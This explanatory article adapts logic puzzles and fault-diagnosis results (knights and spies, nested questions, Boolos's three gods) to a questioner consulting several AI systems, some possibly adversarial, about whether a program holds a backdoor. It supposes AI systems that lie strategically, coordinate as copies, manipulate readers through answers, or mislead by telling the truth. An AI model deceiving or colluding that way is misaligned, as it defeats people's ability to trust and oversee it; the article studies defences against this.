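# Finding a trustworthy oracle among unreliable or adversarial AI systems

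## What is the problem, and what is assumed about the sources?

A questioner can consult several sources and knows that some may give false answers, but not which ones. Finding a trustworthy oracle means identifying a reliable source, or at least getting one true answer, using only questions. A source, which some of the literature calls an oracle, is anything that answers questions, such as a person in a logic puzzle, a processor in a computer, an AI model or one running copy of it. The problem matters when the questioner cannot check an answer afterwards, for instance because an AI system knows far more about the subject than she does.

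### Puzzles, faulty computers and confined AI

Logicians know the problem from puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Raymond Smullyan gave the puzzles their name in 1978, though the philosopher Nelson Goodman had printed one about truthful nobles and lying hunters in the *Boston Post* in 1931. Wildon (2009), in *Knights, spies, games and ballot sequences*, studies a harder version. A room holds a known number of people, with more knights than spies. Knights always tell the truth, spies may lie or tell the truth, and everyone knows what everyone else is. A visitor may ask one person at a time whether another is a knight or a spy, and wants to identify everyone in as few questions as possible. Wildon, on the web page *Knights and Spies*, credits Pavel Blecher with a similar solution from 1983.

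Computer engineers had met much the same structure by the 1960s. Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, imagined a computer built of units that test one another. A working unit reports correctly on the unit it tests. A faulty unit may report anything, so its verdict can't be relied on even when it is right. The journal version came out in 1967, and engineers call the model PMC after the three authors' initials. Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022), in *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors*, note that its faults match what engineers now call Byzantine errors, meaning arbitrary behaviour, even though the 1967 model assumed no malicious components. The units correspond to the people in Wildon's room, and the tests to questions about identity.

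The word "oracle" entered AI research through a proposal for keeping very capable systems safe. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an Oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions. This definition limits what the system can do but doesn't require its answers to be true. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) points out that even a perfectly confined system affects the world through its answers, and could use them to manipulate or bribe the people who read them. *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a forum about AI risk, reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's further objection that any oracle will behave to some degree like an agent, because picking the few true beliefs out of the many false ones is already the pursuit of a goal. If he is right, an oracle's false answer could serve a purpose rather than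 be a mistake.

Much of this discussion concerns a single oracle. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) prove theorems about one all-knowing AI that advises two opponents in public, then ask whether anyone could build one. They observe that if one oracle exists, more than one probably could, and suggest that future work could study users who consult several imperfect oracles. The older results on knights and faulty processors address that case, though in a very idealized form.

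### Five systems and one fact

Suppose a questioner has five AI systems, A to E. At most two are adversarial and answer truly or falsely as suits them. The others, at least three, answer every question correctly. She needs the answer to one yes-no question, such as whether a long computer program contains a backdoor, and she cannot read the program well enough to check for herself. She may ask any system about the program or about whether another system is a truth-teller. She does not know how many systems are adversarial or which ones, so there are sixteen possible arrangements: one with no adversarial system, five with one and ten with two.

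She could want any of three things, and they come at different prices.

| Goal | What it allows her to do | Questions needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the fact | Act on this one answer | At most 4 |
| Find one truth-teller | Get every later answer for a single question | 3 |
| Identify every source | Also decide which systems to stop using | 6 |

*Searching for knights and spies* (Wildon, 2014) proves a general formula for the number of questions needed to find one knight, which gives the three. The six comes from Wildon's 2009 solution for the whole room. In both cases, no plan can guarantee success with fewer questions. The four is the three questions needed to find a knight plus one to ask it about the program.

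She could also skip the search and ask all five systems about the program. At least three answers will be true, so the majority is right. This takes up to five questions and may teach her nothing about the systems. If all five answer yes, the fact is settled, but any of the sixteen arrangements is still possible. For a single fact, the difference between four questions and five hardly matters. For ten facts, finding a truth-teller and asking it about each one takes thirteen questions in all, while polling all five systems each time takes fifty.

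Classifying every source takes more questions than finding one to rely on, because some sources can stay in doubt long after others are known to be reliable. Preparata and colleagues therefore distinguished identifying every faulty unit at once from identifying at least one. Their first example has five units in a ring, at most two of them faulty. Each unit tests the next, so A reports on B, B on C, C on D, D on E, and E on A. Suppose E reports that A is faulty, A reports that B is faulty, and the other three reports are favourable. If E were faulty, then D, which reported that E works, would be faulty too, and so would C, which reported that D works. That would make three faulty units, so E must work and A must be faulty. Similar reasoning shows that C and D work. B remains in doubt because A's report on it is unreliable, and the same five reports can occur whether A alone is faulty or both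 A and B are. Asking C, D or E about B would settle whether it is faulty, for a total of six questions.

### Four types of source

A truth-teller answers every question correctly. Puzzle writers call it a knight, and complexity theorists call it an honest oracle. A liar, which puzzle writers call a knave, answers every yes-no question falsely. A random source answers by chance, so its replies carry no information. An adversarial source gives true or false answers as it chooses, and may coordinate with other adversarial sources. Wildon calls it a spy, and engineers call it a corrupt node.

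A source that always lies is easy to handle. The questioner can expose it with one question, such as whether two and two make four, and then reverse its answers, which makes them as useful as a truth-teller's. A source that answers at random is worse, because reversing its answers gains her nothing. But it will soon get an easy question wrong, and then she can exclude it.

No such test is certain to catch an adversarial source. It can answer a hundred easy questions correctly and then lie on the one that matters. It can also lie every time for as long as that helps, or scatter its errors so that they look random. An adversarial source can produce any record of answers that a truth-teller, a liar or a random source could. So a method guaranteed to work with at most two adversarial systems among the five also works if those two are liars or random sources. The reverse does not hold, because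 a method built for liars reverses their answers, and an adversarial source that knows this can defeat it by telling the truth.

Spies can often obstruct the questioner most by telling the truth. Wildon's strategy for identifying everyone in the room saves her one question each time false accusations lead her to set aside a knight. If the spies always answer truthfully, she never saves a question this way. With three knights and two spies in random order, his formula gives an average of 5.4 questions when the spies always lie and six when they always tell the truth.

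In the example, the two bad systems' freedom to choose when to lie makes it harder to identify all five systems, but not to find one truth-teller. If the bad systems always lied, four well-chosen questions would identify all five, because each answer would show whether the system giving it and the system it describes are of the same type. With adversarial systems, the number rises to six. Wildon shows that finding one truth-teller takes three questions in the worst case, whether the bad systems always lie or are adversarial. This result is surprisingly good, but it depends heavily on its assumptions.

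### What the formal results assume

The puzzles grant the questioner a good deal. Six assumptions carry most of the weight.

1. A source keeps its type. A truth-teller does not turn adversarial between one question and the next. *Hybrid Fault diagnosis capability analysis of Hypercubes under the PMC model* (2017) lists the same condition for computers, where every fault is permanent. Small exceptions do real damage. A question about what a source would answer to another question can get the truth from a constant truth-teller and a constant liar alike, but Regan (2015), in *Games With Oracles That Lie*, tries a version of it on a truth-teller who may lie just once, and it fails. In the example, a system that changed type after the three questions that picked it out would leave the questioner trusting it for no reason.

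2. A truth-teller knows the truth. It has to be correct, which is more than being sincere. In the PMC model a working unit never misjudges the unit it tests. Duarte and colleagues describe later work that drops this condition, and in their own model a working process can wrongly suspect another of having failed when the other is only slow. An AI system that means well but gets the program wrong is no truth-teller in the sense used here. The safe course is to count it among the two adversarial systems, which uses up part of the allowance on an honest mistake.

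3. Each source knows the type of every other. Wildon says so outright for the people in his room, and in a computer the test takes the place of the knowledge. This is a strong thing to assume of AI systems, since C may have no way to tell whether D is deceptive. The three-question search for a truth-teller depends on it completely. Polling all five systems about the program does not, because no system then has to judge another.

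4. A source must answer, and in the permitted form. It cannot stay silent, plead ignorance or give a long reply that commits it to nothing. The form also keeps questions clear. Wildon points out that a knight would not know how to answer "would person 2 support person 3?" if person 2 is a spy, because a spy might do either. The same knight has no difficulty with "is either person 2 a spy, or person 3 a knight?" Another part of the form is whether the questioner may choose each question in the light of earlier answers. Wildon's counts assume that she may, whereas the ring of five units has all its tests laid down in advance.

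5. The number of bad sources has a known limit. In the example it is two out of five, which guarantees an honest majority, and without such a majority even every permitted question may fail to identify anyone. The questioner has to bring the limit with her. Answers can sometimes refute it, when no arrangement with two or fewer adversarial systems fits everything the five have said. They can never confirm it, since a larger group could give exactly the same answers.

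6. Bad sources may coordinate, or they may not. The guarantees cover both cases. In Wildon's proofs a single opponent supplies every answer in the room and does not even have to decide beforehand who the spies are, so long as some permitted arrangement fits the answers given so far. No group of real conspirators could do better than that. If the bad sources act separately, the questioner may finish sooner on average, but she needs no new method. Nor do AI systems have to exchange messages to act as a group: two copies of one model may give the same false answer simply because they are copies.

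## Which question gets a true answer from a liar and a truth-teller alike?

If a questioner knows that a source is either a truth-teller or a liar, but not which, one question is enough to get the truth. Scientific American's *Math Puzzle* gives the standard example, and the magazine printed a version of it in February 1957. A logician on an island of truth-tellers and liars comes to a fork in the road, where one branch leads to a village. He may ask a bystander one question, but he can't tell whether the bystander is a truth-teller or a liar.

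The logician can't find the way by asking "Does this road lead to the village?", because a truth-teller says yes about the right road and a liar says yes about the wrong one. So he points to one of the roads and asks, "If I asked you whether this road leads to the village, would you say yes?" This is a nested question, meaning a question about how the source would answer another question. The logician takes that road if the bystander says yes, and the other road if he says no.

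### Why the two falsehoods cancel

Let Q stand for the statement that the road leads to the village. The bystander is either a liar or a truth-teller, and Q is either true or false, so there are four cases.

| Source | Is Q true? | Its answer to Q itself | True answer to the nested question | Its answer to the nested question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-teller | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Truth-teller | No | No | No | No |
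| Liar | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Liar | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The last column matches the "Is Q true?" column in every row. In the third row, for instance, the road does lead to the village and the bystander is a liar. If the logician asked him directly whether it does, he would say no. The true answer to the nested question is therefore no, but he lies about that too and says yes, which is the correct answer about the road.

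In arithmetic terms, let +1 mean yes and −1 mean no, let *q* be the true answer, and let *s* be +1 for a truth-teller and −1 for a liar. The source answers a direct question with *s* × *q*. It answers the nested question with *s* × *s* × *q*, which is always *q*, since both 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 make 1. A third layer ("if I asked you whether you would say yes, would you say yes?") multiplies by *s* once more, so the answer is *s* × *q* again and depends on whether the source lies. Rabern and Rabern (2008), in *A simple solution to the hardest logic puzzle ever*, call the result the embedded question lemma. Their one-sentence proof for truth-tellers and liars is that a double positive and a double negative both make a positive. They note that Smullyan used a question of this kind in 1978.

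The trick works even when the logician doesn't understand the replies. *Win a New Martin Gardner Book #5* (Cambridge University Press, 2008) describes a letter that two readers sent to *Scientific American* in 1957. Suppose the islanders answer "pish" or "tush", and the logician knows that one means yes and the other no, but not which. He can ask the bystander, "If I asked you whether this is the right road, would you say 'pish'?" and take the road if the reply is "pish". Say that "pish" means no, the bystander is a truth-teller and the road is the right one. The bystander would answer the direct question with "tush", so his truthful answer to the logician's question is no, which is "pish". *A logical treatment of noise* (Vallstrom, 2022) proves the general rule by going through the combinations of source, fact and meaning.

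Because both types give the same answer, the logician learns about the road but not about the bystander. Asking "Are you a truth-teller?" wouldn't reveal the bystander's type, since everyone on the island says yes. "If I asked you whether you are a truth-teller, would you say yes?" gets a yes from truth-tellers and a no from liars, and Rabern and Rabern use it to tell the two apart. Asking whether two and two make four is a simpler way to do this.

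The nested question works only if the liar lies about his own behaviour as reliably as he lies about roads. An islander who lied only about roads would truthfully report that he would say no about the right one, and would send the logician the wrong way. The liar must also know what he would have said, and whether language models can predict their own answers is a separate, empirical question. The nested question corrects for lies but not for sincere mistakes. If an AI system wrongly believes that a program has no backdoor, it will say no when the questioner asks whether there is one, and no again when she asks whether it would say yes.

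### Two other questions that work

Nelson Goodman was uneasy about asking what someone would say in circumstances that never arise, so he devised a question for the fork that avoids this. A biconditional question, which joins two statements with "if and only if", avoids it too. The combined statement is true when both parts are true or both are false. Nautilus' *How to Solve the Hardest Logic Puzzle Ever* (2015) takes the method from George Boolos, a philosopher of logic at MIT, and illustrates it with someone who can't remember whether Pluto is a dwarf planet. The question to ask is, "Are you a knight if and only if Pluto is a dwarf planet?"

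For a truth-teller, the first half of the statement, that he is a truth-teller, is true. The whole statement is therefore true exactly when Pluto is a dwarf planet, and he reports this correctly. For a liar, the first half is false, so the whole statement is true exactly when Pluto is not a dwarf planet. He lies about this, so he says yes exactly when Pluto is a dwarf planet. The answer is still reversed twice, but one reversal now comes from the wording of the question and the other from his lie.

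Few people can follow a question that uses "if and only if". Cambridge University Press prefers a wording that Warren Haggstrom suggested to Martin Gardner, the puzzle's best-known populariser. The traveller asks whether exactly one of two statements is true: "you are a liar" and "this road leads to a village". If the road does lead to a village, only the second statement is true of a truth-teller, so he says yes. Both are true of a liar, so the correct answer is no and he also says yes.

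The nested question and the biconditional are logically equivalent. Fujita (2021), in *On formalization of logic puzzles a la Smullyan*, writes any exchange as X ↔ A ↔ Y, where ↔ means "if and only if", X is the statement in question, A is "the source is a truth-teller" and Y is "the source answers yes". Putting one exchange inside another gives (X ↔ A ↔ Y) ↔ A ↔ Y. The order of the terms makes no difference, and A ↔ A and Y ↔ Y are always true, so both pairs cancel, leaving X.

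To answer the nested question, though, the source has to predict its own reply. The biconditional requires no prediction, but the source must know its own type. A source that answers everything falsely but believes it is a truth-teller would judge the biconditional true when Q is true, then reverse that judgement and say no.

A third question is the best known, because the heroine of the 1986 film *Labyrinth* asks it. She faces two doors and two guards, one who tells the truth and one who lies, and asks one guard whether the other would tell her that a particular door leads to the castle. The truth-teller accurately reports the liar's false answer, and the liar misreports the truth-teller's true answer. Either way she gets the wrong answer about the door, so she has to reverse it. Perucca's *The Hardest Logic Puzzle Ever* sets the same task with two envelopes, one of which holds a prize,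 and gives this question and the biconditional as alternative solutions.

Asking one guard what the other would say depends on having one guard of each type. In the arithmetic above, the reply is *s* × *t* × *q*, where *t* is +1 or −1 according to the other guard's type. If the guards are of opposite types, *s* × *t* is −1 and the reply is always false. If both are truth-tellers or both are liars, *s* × *t* is +1 and the reply is always true. So the questioner doesn't need to know which guard is which, but she does need to know whether they are alike. The guard she asks must also know the other's type, or at least what the other would say. With two AI systems of unknown honesty, she would rarely have grounds to assume that exactly one lies. On the island, the logician needs only one bystander, because he can ask what a member of the other tribe would say, but that also relies on there being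 exactly two tribes with opposite habits.

### When the answer is a number

A liar has only one false answer to a yes-no question. *Two Agents, One Prompt, and Your Weight* (Mossel and Schrieber, 2025) allows more possible answers. Someone faces one truth-teller and one liar, doesn't know which is which, and wants to learn her own weight by asking one of them a single question. The reply must come from an agreed set, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 100.

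The nested question works at the fork because there are only two possible answers, so a liar who avoids the false one must give the true one. It is unreliable when there are a hundred and one. Suppose she weighs 70 kg and asks, "What would you say if I asked how much I weigh?" The truth-teller says 70. The liar might have said 82 if she had asked directly, so to lie about that he can name any other number, which could be 70 but could also be 55. If he picks a new number every time, there may not even be a definite answer that he would have given.

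Mossel and Schrieber offer three ways to repair the puzzle.

In the simplest case, the liar follows a fixed rule that the questioner knows, such as adding 10 kg to the true weight. Suppose the true weight is 70 kg, and she asks either guard what the other would say. The truth-teller reports the liar's answer, 80. The liar knows the truth-teller would say 70, adds ten and also says 80. She subtracts ten to get the true weight. She has to ask about the other guard here, because the liar, asked what he himself would say, would add ten twice and answer 90, while the truth-teller would still say 70. Mossel and Schrieber concede that a liar is unlikely to follow such a simple rule, and that the questioner is even less likely to know it.

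The next liar may give any false answer. If the questioner weighs 70 and asks him directly for her weight, he picks a number at random from the set, and any number except 70 could come up. She instead asks the guard for a number "that you could provide if I asked you for my weight". The truth-teller could only provide 70, so he says 70. The liar could provide any number except 70, so his only false reply to this request is 70. The same reasoning supports another suggested question, which asks for a number that a guard of the opposite type would definitely not give.

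This works only if the liar could give any wrong weight when asked directly, because then the true weight is the only false reply he can give to the request. A liar who always exaggerated could never say 60 when asked directly, so 60 would be a false reply to the request and he could give it. Mossel and Schrieber also say that the liar's answer to any question is never the true weight, yet their solution has him state it. Their definition has to cover only his answers to the direct question.

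The last repair forces the liar to choose between two values, so it makes no assumption about how he chooses his lies. The questioner describes an imaginary world in which every agent must give either her true weight or a number ten higher, and asks what the guard would answer there. If the true weight is 70, the truth-teller says 70. The liar would say 80 in that world, so he lies about it and says 70. Zero and the true weight would work equally well as the two values.

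The argument holds only if the restriction applies to the liar's actual reply as well as the imagined one, because 55 is also a false report of what he would have said. The questioner can't enforce this herself without knowing her weight. Mossel and Schrieber acknowledge that they can assume less about how the agents cheat only by requiring them to follow instructions more strictly.

Most of this ingenuity is needed only to manage with a single question. If she could ask more, she could use the ordinary nested question to ask whether her weight is above 50, then whether it is above 25 or 75, depending on the answer, and so on. By halving the range each time, she could find a whole number between 0 and 100 in seven questions, provided the source either always lies or always tells the truth.

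Mossel and Schrieber compare the puzzle to writing a prompt for a language model without knowing whether it always lies or always tells the truth. They think a well-chosen prompt could get useful information even from a lying model, but only if the person writing it partly understands the model's internal logic. That condition is demanding, and a model that is usually right, sometimes wrong and possibly deceptive on a few subjects matches neither guard in the puzzle, since one always lies and the other always tells the truth.

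After finding their own solutions, they also tried the puzzle on ChatGPT. It first proposed the classic nested question, then accepted the correction when they explained the flaw. Next it raised the case of the liar who follows a fixed rule and analysed it correctly. For the liar who may give any false answer, it concluded that one question could not be enough. When they supplied the right question, ChatGPT analysed it correctly with some help, but its argument for a version without probabilities made no sense. This was one conversation with an unspecified version in 2025, so it is weak evidence about what later models can do.

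### A source that follows no rule

Every question so far relies on the source obeying some rule, and a small change to that rule can make a question fail. In Regan's version of the puzzle, the truth-teller may lie once, and the nested question becomes "could you say yes?" If the road is the wrong one, he could still say yes to the direct question by using his lie, so he can truthfully answer yes. If the road is the right one, he can use his lie immediately by answering no. Either reply is therefore possible on either road. Asking what he would say if asked twice avoids the problem, but Regan regards that as close to cheating.

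An adversarial source has far more freedom than the liar in the puzzle, who makes every statement false, whether or not that misleads anyone. A deceptive system tries to make the questioner believe something false, and it can sometimes do this by telling the truth about itself. Suppose that the program contains a backdoor, that system A wants to hide it, and that the questioner asks A whether it would say yes if she asked about a backdoor. A can mislead her by truthfully answering no, since it would have said no.

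No series of questions, however clever, can guarantee the right conclusion about whether Q is true if the only source follows no rule. Suppose the questioner chooses each question based on the earlier replies. The source could give the same replies whether Q is true or false. Because her questions depend only on those replies, she would ask the same questions and draw the same conclusion in both cases, and she would be wrong in one of them.

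Choosing questions at random doesn't help her, because the source can always answer as a truth-teller would if Q were false. She then concludes that Q is true with some probability *p*, which is the same whether Q is true or false. Her chance of error is *p* if Q is false and 1 − *p* if Q is true. These add up to one, so her worst-case chance of error is at least a half, which is no better than tossing a coin. A single random source is no more useful to her.

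The proof assumes that her only evidence is the replies. She might do better if she could check a reply against the program or knew something about what the source wanted. Suppose she knew that A would never say anything to discourage her from installing the program unless it was true. She could then believe A if it said there was a backdoor, but its assurance that there was none would still be very weak evidence.

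## What if one of the sources answers at random?

A questioner learns nothing from a random source alone, but she can work around it if she has other sources to ask. George Boolos based a puzzle on this, "The Hardest Logic Puzzle Ever", published in the *Harvard Review of Philosophy* in 1996. He credited Raymond Smullyan with the idea and the computer scientist John McCarthy with the added complication that the answers come in an unknown language.

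Boolos's puzzle has three gods, A, B and C, whose names are True, False and Random in some order. True always speaks truly, False always speaks falsely, and Random speaks truly or falsely by chance. The questioner has to work out which god is which by asking three yes-no questions, each put to only one god. The gods understand English but reply only with "da" or "ja". One of these words means yes in their language and the other means no, but she can't tell which is which.

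Boolos added that the solver may question the same god more than once, and may wait for each reply before choosing the next question and which god to ask. He specified that the flip of a coin hidden in Random's brain decides whether Random speaks truly, and that Random always replies "da" or "ja". The puzzle also assumes that each god knows who the others are.

Boolos led up to the puzzle with easier ones, and Nautilus' *How to Solve the World's Hardest Logic Puzzle* retells one about playing cards. A dealer lays two aces and a jack face down in a row. You point to a card and ask him one yes-no question. If the card is an ace, he answers truthfully, and if it is the jack, he answers at random. You then have to pick a card that is certainly an ace. One solution is to point to the middle card and ask whether the left one is an ace. If he says yes, you pick the left card, and if he says no,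 you pick the right. When the middle card is an ace, his answer is true and leads you to the other ace. When it is the jack, his answer is random, but both of the other cards are aces, so you pick an ace either way.

### Finding a god who is not Random

The three-question solution starts with the same trick. Rabern and Rabern first ask B, "If I asked you whether A is Random, would you say 'ja'?" The questioner then turns to C if B replies "ja" and to A if he replies "da".

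| Who is Random? | B's reply | Whom she asks next |
|---|---|---|
| A | "ja" | C |
| B | Either word | C or A |
| C | "da" | A |

She never turns to Random. If B is True or False, his reply correctly tells her whether A is Random, so she knows which of A and C to avoid. If B is Random, his reply is uninformative, but neither A nor C is Random, so she can safely turn to either. The question doesn't identify any of the gods, since four of the six possible arrangements remain after either reply.

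The nested form cancels out the unknown language as well as the lies, as it did with "pish" and "tush". As before, let *s* be the source's type and *q* the true answer, and let *m* be +1 if "ja" means yes and −1 if it means no. If asked a question directly, the god says "ja" when *s* × *q* × *m* is +1. The nested question asks whether he would do so, which brings in *s* and *m* again. He therefore says "ja" when *s* × *s* × *m* × *m* × *q* is +1, and that product equals *q*. So "ja" always indicates that the true answer is yes, even if the word means no.

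Suppose B says "da", so she turns to A. She asks him, "If I asked you whether you are True, would you say 'ja'?" His reply shows whether he is True or False. Then she asks, "If I asked you whether B is Random, would you say 'ja'?" That tells her which of the other two is Random, and she identifies the last one by elimination.

Suppose A is True, B is Random and C is False, "ja" means no, and B's first reply happens to be "da". She then asks A whether he would say "ja" if asked whether he is True. He would say "da", so his truthful answer is no, which is "ja", and she correctly concludes that he is True. He also says "ja" when she asks the same kind of question about whether B is Random, so B is Random and C must be False. If B had first said "ja", she would have put the same two questions to C and reached the same conclusion. Either way, she solves the puzzle without finding out which word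 means yes. Rabern and Rabern add that the method works even if each god has a private language.

Boolos's solution used "if and only if" questions. Roberts described a simpler solution in *Some Thoughts about the Hardest Logic Puzzle Ever* (2001), but Perucca keeps to "if and only if". Once she has found a god who isn't Random, she asks him whether it is true that two plus two is four if and only if "da" means yes. True replies "da" and False replies "ja", whichever word means yes.

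Boolos described the first move as finding a god who is certainly not Random. The order matters because a question about some outside fact is wasted if Random answers it, whereas the question about A is useful whoever answers it. A questioner who wanted to learn only one fact would need just two questions. She would ask the one about A, then ask the god it led her to a nested question about the fact. She would not learn whether that god was True or False. Learning ten facts this way would take eleven questions.

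She could instead test A with nested questions whose answers she already knows, but this would not give her certainty. True and False always get such questions right, and Random gets each one right half the time. If all six arrangements are equally likely, the chance that A is Random falls from one in three to one in five after one right answer, and to one in 2,049 after ten. The single question about A identifies a god who is certainly not Random, but only because at most one god is Random and the other two know which.

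The argument also holds if Random is replaced by an adversarial source that chooses its answers deliberately. Whatever it replied, the questioner would still put both of her remaining questions to one of the other two gods, so the adversarial source would have no further chance to mislead her. The number of bad sources matters more than how they choose their answers. Fujita and Kurata (2023) generalise the puzzle in *Boolos' "The Hardest Logic Puzzle Ever" and coinduction* and find that whether a solution exists depends on the number of Randoms.

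### Speaking at random and answering at random

Boolos's rule about the coin makes his puzzle easier than he seems to have intended. The coin decides whether Random speaks truly or falsely, so on any one question he behaves like either True or False. Rabern and Rabern point out that this can make him predictable. He always says no to the question "Are you going to answer this question with a lie?" If the coin makes him truthful, the true answer is no, so he says no. If it makes him lie, the true answer is yes, so he still says no.

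A nested question can therefore get the truth even from Random. Rabern and Rabern word it as "If I asked you Q in your current mental state, would you say 'ja'?" In the arithmetic, the coin sets *s* to +1 or −1, and *s* cancels because it has the same value both times it appears. The phrase "in your current mental state" prevents Random from tossing the coin again for the imagined question, which could give *s* two different values. With this wording, the questioner can treat all three gods as truthful. She can ask A whether he is Random and continue from there, and she could learn an outside fact from any of them with one question.

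Rabern and Rabern restored the difficulty by changing the rule so that the coin decides whether Random says "da" or "ja". His reply doesn't depend on the question, so no wording can get information from him. This makes him a random source in the sense used in the earlier sections. They say most commentators had assumed he worked this way all along. The three-question solution above still works, because it doesn't rely on anything he says.

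An AI system that picked "yes" or "no" at random would be like the amended Random, while one that decided at random, for each question, whether to tell the truth or lie would be like Boolos's Random. The difference is easy to miss from outside because both would be right about half the time on direct questions. But a nested question would get the truth from the second system, even when it was lying, and no information from the first.

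Colomina-Almiñana and Stinga (2018), in *Boolos' Hardest Logic Puzzle Ever in Its Purest Form*, defend Boolos's original rule. They complain that Rabern and Rabern never explain what they mean by saying that the rule trivialises the puzzle, and never solve the original explicitly. This seems unfair, because Rabern and Rabern prove that a nested question gets a true answer from every one of Boolos's gods, so any way of identifying three truthful gods also solves his puzzle once the questioner rewords the questions in nested form.

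### Questions that a god cannot answer

Rabern and Rabern found a way to solve the puzzle for certain with two questions, by asking something that a god can't answer. If every question got a yes or a no, two questions would have only four possible pairs of replies, too few to distinguish the gods' six possible arrangements.

Rabern and Rabern's example is to ask a god whether he will answer this very question with his word for no. True can't reply with his word for yes, because he would be falsely claiming that his answer is no. He can't reply with his word for no either, because he would be falsely denying it. In their version his head explodes, while other writers have him stay silent. False can give either reply, because both are lies. If silence counts as a third answer, two questions with three outcomes each have nine possible pairs of outcomes, which is more than enough for the six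 arrangements of the gods.

Rabern and Rabern first try the idea on three gods who always speak truly, answer in English, and are called Zephyr, Eurus and Aeolus in some order. The questioner asks A whether at least one of these is true:

- B is Eurus.
- B is Zephyr, and A is going to answer no to this question.

If B is Eurus, A says yes. If B is Aeolus, both statements are false and A says no. If B is Zephyr, the question reduces to whether A will answer no, which he can't answer truthfully. The first question therefore identifies B, and a second, put to B, identifies the other two. Since a nested question makes Boolos's gods answer as truthful gods would, a reworded version of this method solves his original puzzle in two questions.

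The method doesn't carry over directly to the amended Random, who replies by chance to anything. In 2010 the philosopher Gabriel Uzquiano solved that version in two questions too. Novozhilov (2012), in *The hardest logic puzzle ever becomes even tougher*, restates his first question, which goes to A. With "ja" and "da" as the two words, it asks whether A would say "ja" to the question of whether one of these holds:

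- B is not Random, and A is False.
- B is Random, and A would reply "da" to this whole question.

If B is not Random, the second statement is false, and the question becomes a nested way of asking A whether he is False. If B is Random, A would have to say "ja" exactly when he says "da", so he stays silent whether he is True or False. If A is Random, his answer depends on the coin. The table lists the arrangements that remain possible after each response, with A, B and C in that order and T, F and R for True, False and Random. Its last column is for a harder puzzle, in which Random may also be silent.

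| A's response | Left open if Random always replies | Left open if Random may stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| "ja" | FTR, RTF, RFT | FTR, RTF, RFT |
| "da" | TFR, RTF, RFT | TFR, RTF, RFT |
| Silence | TRF, FRT | TRF, FRT, RTF, RFT |

If Random always replies, the first question leaves the questioner with at most three possible arrangements. If the answer is "ja" or "da", she knows that B is not Random. She can then ask B a similar question that True can't answer if A is Random, and its three possible outcomes distinguish the three arrangements. If the first question is met with silence, she only needs to ask C an ordinary nested question about whether he is True. So even with two questions, she starts by finding a god who isn't Random.

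### When silence may mean nothing

Uzquiano himself then proposed a harder puzzle, in which Random chooses at random between saying "da", saying "ja" and staying silent. Wheeler and Barahona (2012), in *Why the hardest logic puzzle ever cannot be solved in less than three questions*, prove that two questions are no longer enough. The god who gets the first question is Random in two of the six possible arrangements, and since Random could respond in any of the three ways, both remain possible whatever the response. The other four arrangements are divided among three responses, so at least one response leaves at least two of them possible. After that response, at least four arrangements remain, and a second question with only three possible responses can't distinguish them all.

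Wheeler and Barahona solve the puzzle in three questions without paradoxes, by relying on what the gods don't know. If the gods spoke English, the questioner could ask A whether he and B would agree on whether Lisbon is south of Oxford. When B is Random, A can't predict B's answer, so he can't be sure whether he would be telling the truth or lying, and he stays silent. When A and B are True and False, in either order, they would disagree, so True says no and False says yes. This leaves the same groups of arrangements as the last column of the table, with "yes" in place of "ja" and "no" in place of "da". If A is silent, for instance, C is not Random. The questioner then asks C the same thing about himself and B, and if C is silent too, B is Random and a third question, to A, settles the rest. Because the gods answer in their own language, the questions need an extra layer of nesting. If True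 and False could foresee what Random would say, they would have no reason to stay silent. For that case Wheeler and Barahona suggest either going back to paradoxes or asking A whether B would always disagree with him about Lisbon.

Wheeler and Barahona end with their own puzzle, in which a god called Devious takes False's place. Devious lies whenever he is certain that he can, and otherwise behaves like Random. If A is silent, the question about Lisbon still shows that C is not Random. But if A says yes or no, any of the three gods could still be Random. The questioner then has to ask C whether he and B would agree, even though C may be Random. Each possible response leaves two arrangements, and the same god is not Random in both, so she puts her last question to him. Three questions are still enough, but she may need the first two to find a god who is not Random.

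Novozhilov makes the puzzle harder differently, by removing the words "da" and "ja". The questioner knows only that the gods share a language with one word for yes and another for no. She learns nothing from the first reply when she hears it, because she can't tell which of the two words it is. In his solution, she asks the gods about the word that would come first if she described both words in English and put her descriptions in alphabetical order. Once she has heard both words, she can sort them and work out what the first reply meant. This relies on the strong assumption that the gods can foresee how she would describe a word she has never heard.

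With this device, three questions are enough if Random follows Boolos's rule and every question has an answer. Two are enough if Random replies by pure chance and she may ask questions that True and False can't answer. If Random replies by pure chance but she may ask only questions they can answer, Novozhilov argues that three are too few. His argument covers only strategies that use the sorting device, and he allows that someone may find a better one.

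Colomina-Almiñana and Stinga reject silence as an answer. Boolos wrote that the gods "will answer all questions in their own language", which Colomina-Almiñana and Stinga take to mean that the questioner may only ask a god what he can answer. They call a question admissible for a god if he will reply "da" or "ja" to it. Whether a question is admissible can depend on what the questioner has already learned. The question about the word that means no is not admissible at the start, because the god might be True, but it becomes admissible once she knows that she is talking to False. They prove that no strategy restricted to admissible questions is certain to solve Boolos's puzzle in fewer than three questions. Two questions allow only four pairs of replies, which are too few to distinguish six arrangements of the gods, and this is the limit that Rabern and Rabern had set out to evade.

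The two sides disagree about Boolos's rules, not the mathematics. Rabern and Rabern read the puzzle as allowing any yes-no question, so the questioner can learn something when a god can't answer. But she can only learn from silence if she knows what makes each kind of source fall silent, and she learns less if a source may also be silent for no reason. If the AI systems she questions answer yes or no to everything, including paradoxes, each question has only two outcomes and she needs at least three questions.

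## How large an honest majority is needed, and how many questions?

Reliable sources are in the majority both in Boolos's puzzle, where one of the three gods is unreliable, and in the example of the program with a possible backdoor, where at most two of the five systems are adversarial. Without such a majority, the questioner can't be certain of finding a truth-teller, however many questions she asks.

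### Why half is too many

Suppose she has only four systems, A to D, and two of them are adversarial. A and B vouch for each other and say that C and D are unreliable, while C and D vouch for each other and say the same of A and B. She could hear these answers whether the truth-tellers are A and B or C and D. Any rule for picking a truth-teller from the answers would pick the same system in both cases, and would be wrong in one of them.

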